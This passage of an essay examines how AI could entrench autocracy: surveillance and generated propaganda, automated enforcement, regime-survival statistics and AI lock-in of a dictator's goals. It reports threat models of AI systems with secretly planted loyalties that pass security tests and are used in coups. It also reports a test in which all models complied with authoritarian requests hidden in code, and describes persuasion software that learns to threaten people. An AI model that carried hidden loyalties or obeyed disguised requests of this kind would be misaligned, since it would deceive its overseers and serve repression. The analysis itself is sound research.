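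Opponents and foreign governments can add fakes of their own. Citizen Lab has documented PRISONBREAK, an AI-assisted campaign to bring down the Iranian government. IBTimes UK's *Israeli-Linked Project Reportedly Using AI to Generate Fake Iranian Victims* (2025) says the campaign used deepfakes and invented people to urge Iranians to revolt, and that the researchers thought an Israeli government body or contractor was most likely responsible. An Iranian analyst counting calls for revolution would have included some of these invented people. The campaign also gave Iranian officials a real example to cite when they wanted to dismiss genuine footage.

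Doubt about recordings hurts official media and also makes surveillance material less useful. Secret police have long blackmailed people with real recordings of affairs or private jokes. If everyone knows that the police can fake such a recording, the victim can claim that hers is fake. The police can still arrest her, but if she only feared what her family would think, the threat to release the recording is weaker.

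The third step of the loop has a deeper problem because people may only pretend to be persuaded, as they may in compulsory chatbot sessions. Suppose the software sends the nurse two messages. One explains that the hospital has cash-flow problems, and she argues with it. The other mentions her flat as a veiled threat, and she replies that she fully trusts the management. If the software judges messages by her replies, it will learn to threaten people and will record their pretended agreement as persuasion.

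Pretence matters less if the ruler only wants to prevent the protest. The software can check whether the nurse met her colleagues and whether anyone came to the gates, and both are harder to fake than a polite reply. The loop should therefore be better at keeping people apart than at changing their beliefs. Its failures may even help with this, since a nurse who suspects that her new friend is software may also become suspicious of her real friends.

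### Worse than the sum of its parts?

The strongest reason to think surveillance and generated media add to each other is that generated media gives the police a cheap way to follow up on a list of suspects who are mostly harmless. In the earlier example, 10,010 people were flagged, and only ten were plotters. Sending two officers to each person for two hours would take about 40,000 hours of work and annoy a great many harmless people. A language model posing as a friendly stranger could send each person twenty short messages for about $500 in total, at $25 per million tokens. Even if reading everyone's file first made this a hundred times more expensive, it would cost only $50,000. Most of the harmless people would ignore the stranger, and few would have a reason to be angry with the government.

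Surveillance also lets a government choose who receives its message. If it warned the whole city against protesting over hospital wages, many people would learn about the wages from the warning. It can avoid this by messaging only the nurse and thirty colleagues.

Both advantages depend on the messages having some effect, and there is little evidence that they would. Most of the operations OpenAI found got almost no response from real people, and the claims that they had silenced dissidents come largely from the operators themselves. Personalised harassment is well documented, though it is often hard to prove which government is behind it. A system that tailors, tests and revises propaganda for each citizen is plausible, but so far it exists mainly in plans and sales material.

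Combining surveillance with generated media is probably worse for anyone trying to organise than the sum of the two, because it can isolate people whom the police have neither the time nor the evidence to arrest. For a ruler who wants sincere belief, the combination may be less useful than the sum of its parts, since people who are watched have a reason to feign belief. For now, combining the two also takes a lot of staff.

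## Whether rulers still need willing people to enforce their orders

If the nurse and thirty of her colleagues go to the hospital gates anyway, the government can use software to find them, frighten them and lie to their friends, but it still needs police officers who are willing to put them in a van. If the protest grows, it may also need soldiers who are willing to shoot.

The political scientist Gunitsky (2026) points out in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that a dictator also depends on censors, propagandists, intelligence analysts and bureaucrats. Any of them can shirk, steal, leak or conspire. The most capable are the most dangerous, because a general who wins wars is also well placed to lead a coup. Dictators have therefore usually promoted loyal but mediocre people and accepted the bad government that results.

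### Manila, February 1986

Ferdinand Marcos, who had ruled the Philippines for twenty years, lost power in four days, largely because his forces would not attack a crowd. He had just claimed victory in an election that many Filipinos believed he had stolen. His defence minister and the deputy chief of the armed forces turned against him and barricaded themselves in two military camps in Manila with a few hundred soldiers. Hundreds of thousands of civilians filled the road outside to protect them.

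Marines in armoured vehicles reached the crowd and turned back. On the third day, a marine colonel with howitzers and mortars aimed at the rebels was ordered to fire. He answered that he was still positioning the guns, and later that he was looking for maps. Helicopter crews ordered to attack one of the camps landed inside it and joined the rebels, and Marcos fled the next day.

Marcos may not have wanted a massacre either, since he told his chief of staff on television that morning not to fire on the crowd. But the helicopter crews had already defected, and more units did so during the day.

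The colonel never openly refused the order, but stalling was enough. Stalling is a much less risky way to resist an order than saying no, because it's hard to prove that an officer who says he is looking for his maps isn't. A crowd facing a weapon that aims and fires by itself would not get those extra hours.

### What AI is supposed to change

Amodei fears a world with too few "fingers on the button", where one person or a handful could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a British research organisation, works out in more detail how that could come about, including in established democracies. It describes three dangers:

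- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him. In one of the report's scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers in a hurry because a rival power is doing the same. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company has its systems build a hidden allegiance into the next generation, which builds it into the one after that. Eventually an army buys a system that passes its security tests and later takes part in a coup.
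- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, break into military computers or plan a takeover.

A coup may not require control of the whole army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough in the past when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Afterwards, the new ruler could replace even the people who helped him. Strikes would also lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

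All of this depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, planning and hacking, and on robots that can fully replace soldiers. AI was far from that level when Forethought published the report in April 2025. It now looks much closer, but building such robots is a separate engineering problem.

AI systems could also refuse orders, if their developers trained them to. O'Keefe et al. (2025) contrast AI that follows the law with "AI henchmen". But refusals are unreliable so far. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, a test of how leading models respond to authoritarian requests, some models refused when the tester asked directly, but all of them complied when he hid the request in code. A ruler with an open-weight model could also try to train it to stop refusing, which is harder to do with a human officer.

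### What a government can do from a distance

Many punishments no longer need anyone present to enforce them. Officials in Henan, for example, could in effect ban people from travelling by remotely assigning them false red health codes.

| Measure | Can software carry it out? | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing a bank account | Yes, if banks' systems accept state orders | Cash, relatives' accounts |
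| Banning travel | Yes, where ticket offices or gates check identity | Private cars, walking |
| Stopping a pension or benefit | Yes | Help from family |
| Blocking a phone or online service | Yes | Borrowed phones, foreign networks |
| Arresting someone | No, although it can say where the person is | Hiding, resisting, a sympathetic officer |
| Holding a prisoner | Partly, since it can watch cells and lock doors | Guards who smuggle or look away |
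| Clearing a square | No | Staying put |

Freezing people's accounts takes far less labour than arresting them. In the earlier example, the police identified 6,000 people from a crowd of 10,000. One official could freeze all their accounts in an afternoon. If each arrest took two officers three hours, arresting them all would take 36,000 hours of work, or 4,500 officers for an eight-hour day, and the government would then need cells and guards for 6,000 people.

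Remote penalties may be enough for a ruler facing scattered critics. A critic who loses her salary and can't board a train has been punished severely without anyone having to face her, and without involving a bank clerk who might have warned her.

Remote penalties are much less useful once people are in the street. In February 2022, Canadian banks froze more than 200 accounts linked to lorry drivers and others who had blocked central Ottawa in protest at Covid rules. The police still had to arrest people and tow the lorries away. A frozen account puts pressure on someone over weeks, but an uprising can bring down a government in four days. Cutting off a whole city also gives people who had stayed at home a grievance.

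### The last mile

Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, makes the gap between surveillance and enforcement the main objection to the idea of an AI police state. "Last mile" is a term from delivery and telephone companies, for whom the final stretch to the customer's door is often the most expensive. Lian argues that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but "seeing is not enforcing". They still rely on coercion, and the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey.

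A ruler could respond by turning the surveillance on the enforcers. Civil servants have been able to resist abuses partly because politicians couldn't see exactly what they thought or did. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa, 2026) argues that AI is changing this by merging records about officials that used to be kept separately, so that leaders can find and punish the disloyal on a large scale.

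A ruler who screens senior officers for disloyalty gets far fewer false alarms than one who looks for rebels in a whole population. Suppose an army has 2,000 senior officers and ten are disloyal. A test that is 99 per cent accurate would flag about ten disloyal officers and 20 loyal ones, so one flag in three would be right, compared with one in 1,000 in the region of a million people. Investigators could spend a month on each of the 30, or the ruler could retire them all. Generals also leave far more records to analyse than farm workers do.

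China has tried something similar against corruption. Gunitsky describes a system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it was watching. This supports Lian's argument, because the officials defeated the system while the government still needed them to govern. But a ruler may fight harder to keep a system that detects coups than one that detects corruption.

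Even perfect monitoring wouldn't make the colonel in Manila fire. Marcos would learn within a minute that the colonel was lying about the maps, but he would then need a second officer willing to arrest the colonel and a third willing to take over the guns. All of them would be wondering whether Marcos was about to lose power. Monitoring should work well against lone dissenters in a stable regime, but badly when many officers are deciding at once whom to obey.

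### Replacing the staff

The other response is to do without willing people. Gunitsky, who developed the argument with Bruce Schneier for *Foreign Affairs*, cites some signs that governments want this. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters don't exist and need no salary. They also can't protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022 when she walked onto a live Russian news programme with an anti-war sign. This may be the most practical link between generated media and enforcement so far, since a ruler who can generate the news needs fewer people to present it.

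Russia's digital development minister said last year that AI could replace half of the country's officials. This year, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would run half of federal government operations within two years. These are only announcements about office work, and nobody has announced anything comparable for riot police.

Gunitsky objects that the ruler would only exchange one dependence for another, because someone has to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler can't judge their work. He and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who ended up choosing emperors. They could delay an alert by a few hours or switch off a recognition system on the day of a coup, perhaps without anyone in the palace noticing. The Kremlin already treats such people carefully. When IT specialists began leaving Russia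 in 2022, it offered them subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription.

Most autocracies would also have to rent their best AI from abroad. In June 2026, an American export order barred foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic complied by switching them off for every customer until the order was lifted at the end of the month. A ruler whose police depended on those models would have lost access to them until then.

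The objection holds for now, but it could weaken. A dictator can pay and watch 200 engineers far more easily than 200,000 soldiers. Washington can't withdraw an open-weight model that runs on his own computers, though it may be less capable. And AI already writes much of the code at the leading companies, so it may take over more of the maintenance. Gunitsky thinks AI will need human engineers for the foreseeable future, but says a prominent AI researcher told him it would soon be fully autonomous.

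### Iran

Iran's experience is a test of both halves of Lian's argument. The protests of 2022 began when a young woman died in the custody of the morality police. Afterward, the government installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the religious dress code. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, the cameras were failing to stop the disobedience even before the latest uprising.

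This is an example of the last-mile problem. A camera can recognise a woman's uncovered head, and a computer can send her a warning or a fine. If she ignores it, someone has to stop her in public, then do the same to the next woman who refuses. The 2022 protests had shown the government how dangerous such an encounter could be.

A new wave of protests began on 28 December 2025 and spread to all 31 provinces. The protests escalated on 8 January, and security forces began killing protesters on a large scale. Human Rights Watch (2026) interviewed 21 people, including witnesses and medical staff, and analysed videos and other evidence. It found that many victims had been shot in the head or torso, which suggests that the forces were not just trying to scatter the crowds.

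Nobody has established how many people died. The authorities announced 3,117 deaths on 21 January. Iran Human Rights had documented at least 3,428 killings by then and thought the true number was significantly higher, according to its *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026). Iran International's *UN probe says Iran protest deaths likely far higher than official figures* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission also considered the toll "much higher" than the official figure. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* says that it may have exceeded 30,000. The documented cases are a minimum, because the government had cut communications and each case needs reliable evidence. They make the official figure hard to believe, but they don't establish a toll of 30,000. In March, the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran (2026) was still investigating.

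The killing restored the government's control, at least for a while. doc.surf's *2026 Iran massacres*, a copy of a Wikipedia article and so only a rough guide, dates this to 19 January, but it also records new protests in western Iran on 16 February and at universities on 21 February. A week later, the United States and Israel began a new wave of airstrikes, so anything that has happened to the regime since then is poor evidence of how long repression alone would have kept it in power.

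For Lian's side, the case shows that the cameras neither enforced the dress code nor prevented the uprising, and that the government survived because armed men were willing to shoot. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* concludes that technological control did not save the government. That goes slightly too far, since cutting off the internet is a crude form of technological control, though it doesn't need AI. The blackout made it harder for people to coordinate and hid the scale of the killing. The government also reportedly arrested more than 24,000 people, and it isn't clear how many of them the police found with the help of cameras.

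The same facts weaken the hope that soldiers will refuse to fire. Officers in Manila would not fire on a crowd praying in front of their vehicles, but in Iran enough officers fired to kill thousands of people within days. A government that can find that many people willing to kill can survive an uprising without robots.

A regime may not find willing enforcers every time, however. If the security forces obey in 19 uprisings out of 20, a regime that faces ten uprisings has a 60 per cent chance of surviving them all. Iran seems to have guarded against refusal by using foreign militias, who have fewer relatives in the crowd. Rulers have long used this method. Gunitsky reports that Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars in 2011 for a battalion of foreigners to put down revolts. Machines would extend this method, since they have no family ties to protesters.

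### How much the machines would have to do

Soldiers' refusal to carry out a massacre can no longer stop a ruler once he needs fewer people for it than are willing to take part. He can reach that point without replacing every soldier.

Suppose an army has 100,000 soldiers, 3,000 of whom would fire on an unarmed crowd whatever happened. If holding the capital takes 20,000 soldiers, the ruler has to rely on 17,000 who might hesitate. If armed drones let one operator do the work of 20 soldiers, he needs only 1,000 operators and can choose them from the most willing 3,000, whom surveillance would help him identify. Even drones that need human operators could therefore make a ruler much less dependent on soldiers who might hesitate, long before robots can replace soldiers entirely.

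Armed drones already exist, though Amodei noted in January 2026 that those in Ukraine were not yet fully autonomous. They are in some ways easier to use against a crowd than against an army, because protesters rarely have jammers or air defences, and a ruler who wants to terrorise people may not care much whom the drones hit. The main obstacle may be keeping enough drones armed, charged and repaired, which still takes people.

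Ordinary repression is harder to automate than a massacre. An arresting officer has to enter a home, identify the suspect, handcuff her if she struggles, search the rooms and bring her back alive. A drone can follow a suspect home and kill her, but it can't arrest her. A ruler with drones and few loyal police might therefore be able to end an uprising but not enforce a dress code. Totalitarian control requires a great deal of this daily work, so automating it would take far more capable robots than a dictator would need just to stay in power.

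Cost probably won't stop a ruler from replacing human enforcers with robots. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. At $18, running 100,000 of them around the clock would cost about $16 billion a year, less than a tenth of what China reportedly spent on keeping order in 2019. But the estimate is for robots that can't yet do the job, and Forethought says they need significant technological progress before they can match humans at all tasks.

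In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) argues that AI systems rebelling against governments would find it much harder to seize power by military means than many in AI safety suppose. A sitting ruler's task is easier, because he already has the bases, the weapons and the authority to order more. Legal limits on such weapons might slow him down, unless he has already removed the people who would apply them.

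An automated army would also bring a danger that Marcos didn't face. His forces defected one unit at a time, over several days. If every drone takes its orders from the same system, whoever captures that system gains control of all of them at once. The secret loyalties and stolen access that Forethought describes can be used against dictators as well as democracies. Even without 100,000 soldiers to worry about, a ruler may have good reason to fear the twenty people who can change the software.

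## How past tyrannies ended, and which endings AI could prevent

Autocracies have fallen to palace coups, popular uprisings, foreign armies and reformers among their own leaders. AI could make some of these endings rarer, and how much longer a regime would then last depends mostly on the endings that remain. The twenty people who can change the software would have a new way to carry out a palace coup if they turned on their ruler.

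### The record

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, dated the beginning and end of 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime as lasting as long as the same rules decide who can lead and who can influence the leader. A regime can therefore outlive several dictators, or give way to another autocracy, as Iran's monarchy gave way to the clerics in 1979.

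The median regime lasted 14 years. The median was 8 years both for military regimes and for regimes in which one person dominated the army and any ruling party. About 2 per cent of monarchies fell each year, compared with 13 per cent of military regimes.

More than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy, so continuous autocratic rule in a country tended to last longer than any one regime. Its median length was 23 or 28 years, depending on the measure of democracy. Many people have lived most of their lives under a series of tyrannies, none of which lasted very long.

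Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, extended the data to 2017 and found that the most common causes of regime collapse had changed. Coups ended about a third of the 198 regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, and protests ended 16 per cent. From 2001 to 2017, coups ended only 9 per cent and protests 23 per cent. Elections ended as many regimes as protests did in that later period, and many of those elections took place amid mass protests.

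The drop in coups may not last. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes since 1789, including democracies. Coups were fairly common in the 1840s, 1850s and 1930s and especially frequent in the 1960s and 1970s, with quieter periods in between. Over the whole period, regimes most often ended through coups or through changes that the people in power made themselves, such as turning a monarchy into a republic. They ended least often through a leader's natural death.

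Regimes also end in waves. About a fifth of all regimes broke down in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe, and almost as many did in the years just after each world war. Between 1880 and the First World War, only 1 to 5 per cent broke down in any given year. A regime that has survived a few quiet decades may not yet have faced such a wave.

### Has digital repression made regimes last longer?

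Frantz and colleagues also tested whether digital repression helps autocracies survive. They combined expert ratings of how much governments used six practices, including monitoring social media, filtering the internet and shutting it down. They then compared the ratings with 41 collapses between 2001 and 2017, excluding foreign invasions. On average, an autocracy had a 3.7 per cent chance of collapsing in a given year.

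Regimes that used more digital repression were less likely to fall. A one-unit increase in the combined rating, slightly more than a typical difference between regimes, was associated with a yearly risk of falling about 1.3 percentage points lower. If digital repression caused the whole difference, a one-unit increase would raise an average regime's chance of lasting a century from about 2 per cent to 9 per cent.

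But when the researchers followed each regime over time, they found that regimes that increased their digital repression were about as likely to fall as before. The difference between regimes was also no longer statistically significant under two other standard methods. Frantz and colleagues call the results mixed, which seems right. Well-organised governments may both last longer and run better censorship, so comparing regimes could easily overstate the benefit of digital repression.

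Comparisons over time could understate how much surveillance helps governments survive, because governments often tighten control when they are already in trouble. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* finds that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. If a government buys cameras during a crisis and falls the next year, the cameras look useless, even if they delayed its fall by six months.

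Successful repression is also hard to see in the data, because a regime that prevents every challenge looks much like one that nobody wanted to challenge. Political Violence at a Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) urges researchers to pay more attention to preventive repression, which acts before an opposition group can threaten the government.

Autocracies last longer than they used to. Frantz and colleagues estimate that the typical dictatorship stayed in power for about ten years between 1946 and 2000, and for almost 25 years since then. AI can't explain much of this increase, because the data end in 2017, before governments had language models that could read everyone's messages.

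Later work gives little sign that AI has had a dramatic effect on established regimes. Carrozza and colleagues conclude that it has not given them total control, but that it lets governments still becoming autocratic buy a surveillance system that took China decades to build. If so, AI's main effect so far may be to create more autocracies rather than prolong existing ones.

### Why ten times safer is still not permanent

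Suppose an autocracy has a 3 per cent chance of falling each year. Its chance of lasting a century is 0.97^100, or about 5 per cent. If AI cut the annual risk tenfold, to 0.3 per cent, the chance of lasting a century would rise to 74 per cent, but the chance of lasting a thousand years would be only about 5 per cent.

| Chance of falling each year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
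|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 0.3% | 74% | 5% | Almost none |
| 0.03% | 97% | 74% | 5% |

Cutting the yearly risk of collapse to a tenth therefore makes a regime last about ten times as long on average. For the people living under it, several centuries may as well be forever. But even a tiny yearly risk, if it never shrinks, makes the regime almost certain to fall eventually.

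A regime has a real chance of lasting for ever only if its risk of falling keeps shrinking. Suppose the risk starts at 0.3 per cent a year and halves every century. The chance that the regime never falls is then about 55 per cent, because the later centuries add so little risk. The assumption isn't absurd, since a ruler who has disarmed everyone else might have less to fear each century. But it requires that nothing new, such as a rival, a technology or a fault in the ruler's own machines, pushes the risk back up.

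Some regimes are already much less likely to fall than the average. Frantz and colleagues date Oman's monarchy to 1741. At the average risk for monarchies, a regime would have well under a 1 per cent chance of lasting that long. Oman's risk was probably below 2 per cent a year for much of that time, though its rulers may have been lucky.

### Preventing one ending leaves the others

AI could prevent every revolt without making autocracies last very long. Autocracies have recently fallen at a rate of 3.7 per cent a year, with protests causing 23 per cent of the falls. Without protests, the yearly risk would drop to about 2.8 per cent, and an average regime's chance of lasting a century would rise from 2 per cent to 6 per cent. Removing every coup as well would raise that chance to about 8 per cent.

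These endings affect each other. Mass protests can persuade generals to stage a coup or frighten a government into holding an election, so preventing protests may prevent some coups and election defeats too. It could also cause other coups, because a disastrous leader's colleagues have more reason to remove him themselves if neither voters nor crowds can.

AI is probably best at preventing revolts, since it can deter people from organising, reduce the number of soldiers a ruler needs and weaken strikes. Coups are harder to prevent because the plotters may be the people who run the surveillance. *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses* (Yoo and Moon, 2025) points out that insiders remove most authoritarian leaders, although research on digital repression has mostly looked at its use against the public. A ruler can have software watch his generals, but someone has to receive its reports. If that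 person is the head of security, he learns before the ruler which generals are disloyal, and he can recruit them instead of arresting them.

Surveillance software can find dissidents, but it doesn't stop a ruler from deciding to change his own regime. Leaders have often done so since 1789. Mikhail Gorbachev had one of the world's largest secret police forces working for him when he began the reforms that preceded the Soviet collapse.

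AI might also make such reforms rarer indirectly, by letting more dictators rule alone, without a party or a loyal officer corps. Geddes and colleagues found that 69 per cent of dictators with highly personal power ended up in exile, in prison or dead straight after losing office, compared with 37 per cent of leaders of ruling-party regimes. The personal dictators therefore had more reason to refuse any deal, and opponents had to force out more than 80 per cent of their regimes.

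### Poverty and defeat

Regimes are more likely to break down in poor countries and when the economy is growing slowly or shrinking, according to Djuve and colleagues. AI could help a ruler stay in power by making the country richer. Amodei thinks powerful AI might allow economies to grow by 10 to 20 per cent a year. Even if most people saw little of the money, the ruler could use it to pay his police and buy off rivals.

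The ruler might also stop needing his subjects' taxes. Governments have a selfish reason to keep people healthy and reasonably content, because they then work harder, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, argues that automation could remove this reason. An economic disaster for the population would then no longer be one for the government, as long as it controlled the datacentres and power stations. No government today is close to being that independent of its people's work. China's rulers abandoned their Covid policy in 2022 partly because it was straining the economy.

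Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. All four had attacked other countries first. A totalitarian government that has nuclear weapons and doesn't attack other countries may already be fairly safe from invasion, even without AI. North Korea is an example.

To remove the foreign threat altogether, a regime would have to dominate its rivals. Amodei fears that the country with the best AI could do this, because each generation of AI can help build the next, making its lead hard to close. He also doubts that nuclear weapons would deter such a country, since its AI might learn to find submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. These are still guesses about systems far more capable than any that existed when he wrote.

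### When the dictator dies

A dictator's death in office seldom destabilises the regime. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), the regime was still in place a year later in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent when the leader left in any other way. Good Authority, a political science site, reports that coups occurred in 6 per cent of the years in which a dictator died, compared with 32 per cent when dictators left by other means.

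Part of the explanation is that a coup or a lost election happens because people want the leader gone, while a heart attack can kill any leader. A dictator who keeps power until he dies has probably also built a strong regime. Guinea was one exception. When its president, Sékou Touré, died during emergency heart surgery in 1984, soldiers seized power before his party could settle on a successor.

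These figures show whether an autocracy survived, but not whether it remained totalitarian, so they may not contradict Caplan, who thought succession was the main weakness of totalitarian regimes. He was worried about something slower than a coup. After Mao died in 1976, Deng soon gave up much of Mao's control over everyday life. The data still count China as a single regime from 1949 onwards, because the Communist Party never lost power, and by that measure the succession went well.

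Even an 87 per cent chance of surviving each ruler's death is too low for a permanent regime. If a ruler dies every 25 years, the regime has a 57 per cent chance of surviving the four deaths in a century, but only a 0.4 per cent chance of surviving the forty in a thousand years.

Several rulers have tried to prolong their lives. 80,000 Hours recounts that Kim Il-sung received blood transfusions from young North Koreans, and that Kazakhstan's Nursultan Nazarbayev spent millions of dollars of public money on longevity research, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink called Nar.

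### Copying a dictator's goals

A dictator might instead have an AI pursue his goals after his death. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most detailed case that this could work. They argue that sufficiently advanced AI could preserve a set of goals almost perfectly and run institutions that keep pursuing them for an extremely long time.

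People can't pass on their goals exactly. A dictator's son grows up with different teachers and enemies, so his idea of the revolution will differ from his father's. Because an AI system is a computer file, the regime could keep identical copies in many places, compare them regularly, and replace any that no longer matched the rest. When a machine wore out, the AI could move to a new one without losing anything.

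This kind of error correction works extremely well. If each part of a copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupted between checks, the wrong version wins a majority vote among three copies about 3 times in a million. With five copies, the chance falls to about 1 in 100 million. The regime could add more copies until the risk was negligible.

The calculation holds only if the copies fail independently. If the original contains a secret loyalty planted by an engineer, or an honest mistake, every copy will have it too, and voting will preserve it. Amodei describes training an AI to follow instructions as "more an art than a science", so a dictator could easily end up preserving exactly goals that differ slightly from the ones he meant.

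An identical file also doesn't guarantee identical policy. Suppose the dictator tells the AI to defend the nation. Three hundred years later, half the population may have moved abroad or merged its economy with a neighbour's, and the AI will have to decide what the nation is without being able to ask him. It might make a reasonable guess at what he would have said, but a long series of guesses can end up far from his original instruction. The AI would also have to keep learning to deal with new weapons and rivals, without letting what it learned change its goals.

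The dictator has to decide who may change those goals after his death. If he lets his heirs change them, they may do what Deng did, and the succession problem returns, but letting nobody change them would make his own mistakes permanent too. While he is alive, he will want the power to correct the system, but someone else could steal that power. Hadshar suggests that people who want to seize power may be less willing to use AI if they think it might turn on them. A dictator who trusts nobody has particular reason to hesitate before giving AI control of his army.

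The argument is therefore much stronger on storing a regime's goals than on politics. It makes a regime with fixed goals look technically possible, if someone can build an AI that reliably pursues those goals and can defend itself against everyone else. But such a regime might not stay totalitarian. Hadshar notes that autocracies repress people partly to protect the ruler, so a ruler who could never lose power would have less reason to censor or torture anyone. Such a ruler might still do so out of spite or fanaticism.

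### Several tyrannies at once

A tyranny may not need to dominate the world to last. Amodei's rival blocs, which he compares to those in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, could each repress their own people even if none could defeat the others. The balance of power between them would protect each bloc's rulers from the others.

If every power were repressive, people would also have no freer country to compare with their own. Caplan thought such comparisons had helped to undo the Soviet and Chinese systems. But repressive powers could still weaken each other from the inside, as Amodei wants democracies' intelligence services to do to autocracies. One could, for example, give another's dissidents the AI they lack. Competition would also push each government to keep upgrading its AI systems, which would make it harder for a ruler to keep those systems' goals fixed.

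Having several tyrannies makes it more likely that at least one falls, and also that at least one lasts. Suppose there are three, each with a 0.3 per cent chance of falling every year, regardless of what happens to the others. The chance that at least one falls within a century is 59 per cent. The chance that at least one lasts a thousand years is 14 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single regime.

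In practice, autocracies would affect each other. Geddes and colleagues count 16 communist countries in 1988, and the old regime survived the next few years in only five of them. Allies that depend on the same patron can collapse together, and so could autocracies that depend on the same AI.

### Three estimates

Few people have put a number on the risk of permanent totalitarianism. Those who have disagree partly because they are estimating different things.

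Caplan's 5 per cent estimate is for a world totalitarian government that emerges within a thousand years and lasts at least a thousand more. He lowers it to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall during that first thousand years, and raises it to 25 per cent if the number falls to one. These figures imply that he sees at most about a 20 per cent chance of a single world state, since a higher chance would push the total above 5 per cent. In a 2008 post for Econlib, he warned that exaggerated fears of other disasters could lead countries to unite under one government and so bring about a worse disaster.

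Clare's estimate covers roughly the next century and depends on AI. He multiplies three guesses:

- a 25 per cent chance that technology makes it possible for a regime to entrench itself
- a 25 per cent chance that a leader or group tries
- a 5 per cent chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed

The result is about 0.3 per cent. The table shows how this changes if one of the guesses becomes a certainty and the other two stay the same.

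| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| The technology certainly makes it possible | 1.3% |
| Someone certainly tries | 1.3% |
| An attempt certainly succeeds | 6.3% |

The third guess matters most because it has the most room to rise. Clare sets it low because he expects the rest of the world to resist, and because a dictator who wanted to rule forever would have to anticipate every future change that could threaten him. Someone who thinks the rapid progress in AI since 2024 has made the technology almost certain would still reach an overall estimate of only a little over 1 per cent, unless they also thought resistance would fail.

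Caplan's and Clare's estimates are closer than they look. Caplan's 5 per cent comes to about 0.5 per cent per century if spread evenly over the ten centuries in which the regime could emerge. This similarity isn't strong confirmation, because Caplan barely considered AI and Clare's calculation is mostly about it.

David Althaus, who has written about the danger of malevolent leaders, disputes the assumption that other countries would resist. He notes that autocracies often help each other, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s and as Russia, China, Iran and North Korea do to some extent today. Autocracies produce perhaps 20 to 25 per cent of the world's income, and a group of them might keep a similar share of the future without conquering anyone. He thinks there could be more than a 1 per cent chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime controls a significant part of the future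 and causes enormous suffering indefinitely.

Althaus was responding to an estimate of about 1 in 30,000, which he took from Clare's article. The article now gives about 1 in 330, so the published estimate seems to have risen roughly a hundredfold, which is a good reason not to take the exact number very seriously.

He agrees with Clare that a single regime is very unlikely to control the whole world, so most of their disagreement is about smaller empires. Clare says that a totalitarian takeover of one powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the distant future. But Clare's third guess requires a decisive advantage over rivals, which a regime that wants to rule only its own people wouldn't need. His 0.3 per cent estimate therefore leaves out much of the danger he thinks may be most likely.

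## Laws, institutions and dispersed technology as checks

A democracy could limit what its own government may do with AI before anyone tries to abuse it. Citizens could also protect themselves with technology that no government controls. Either would be far easier than bringing down a regime that already has surveillance cameras and drones. But many of these protections work only while the government obeys its courts.

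### What American law allows

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant to search someone's home or phone. They can often get two other large sources of information without a warrant.

Phone apps and websites record where people go and what they read, and firms called data brokers buy and resell the records. Government agencies can buy location histories, purchases and demographic details in bulk, according to *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026). In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. The government has argued that the ruling doesn't apply to data its agencies buy and that buying it breaks no law. Civil liberties groups say the practice violates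 the Fourth Amendment. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required a warrant for such purchases, but the Senate did not take it up.

The other source is what people do in public. American courts have long held that people can't expect privacy in what they knowingly show to strangers, so police may film a street without a warrant. In his January essay, Amodei argued that it would probably be constitutional for the government to record every conversation in public places, and AI could then transcribe and interpret the recordings.

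Courts have set some limits on surveillance. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled against a Baltimore police programme that photographed most of the city from planes for up to 12 hours a day, because the police could use the images to reconstruct people's movements over several days. A network of street cameras with AI could track people in much the same way, but the ruling concerned planes and binds courts in only five states.

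The freedom to record in public also helps citizens. Most federal appeals courts recognise a right to film the police.

### Judges who rule before the system is built

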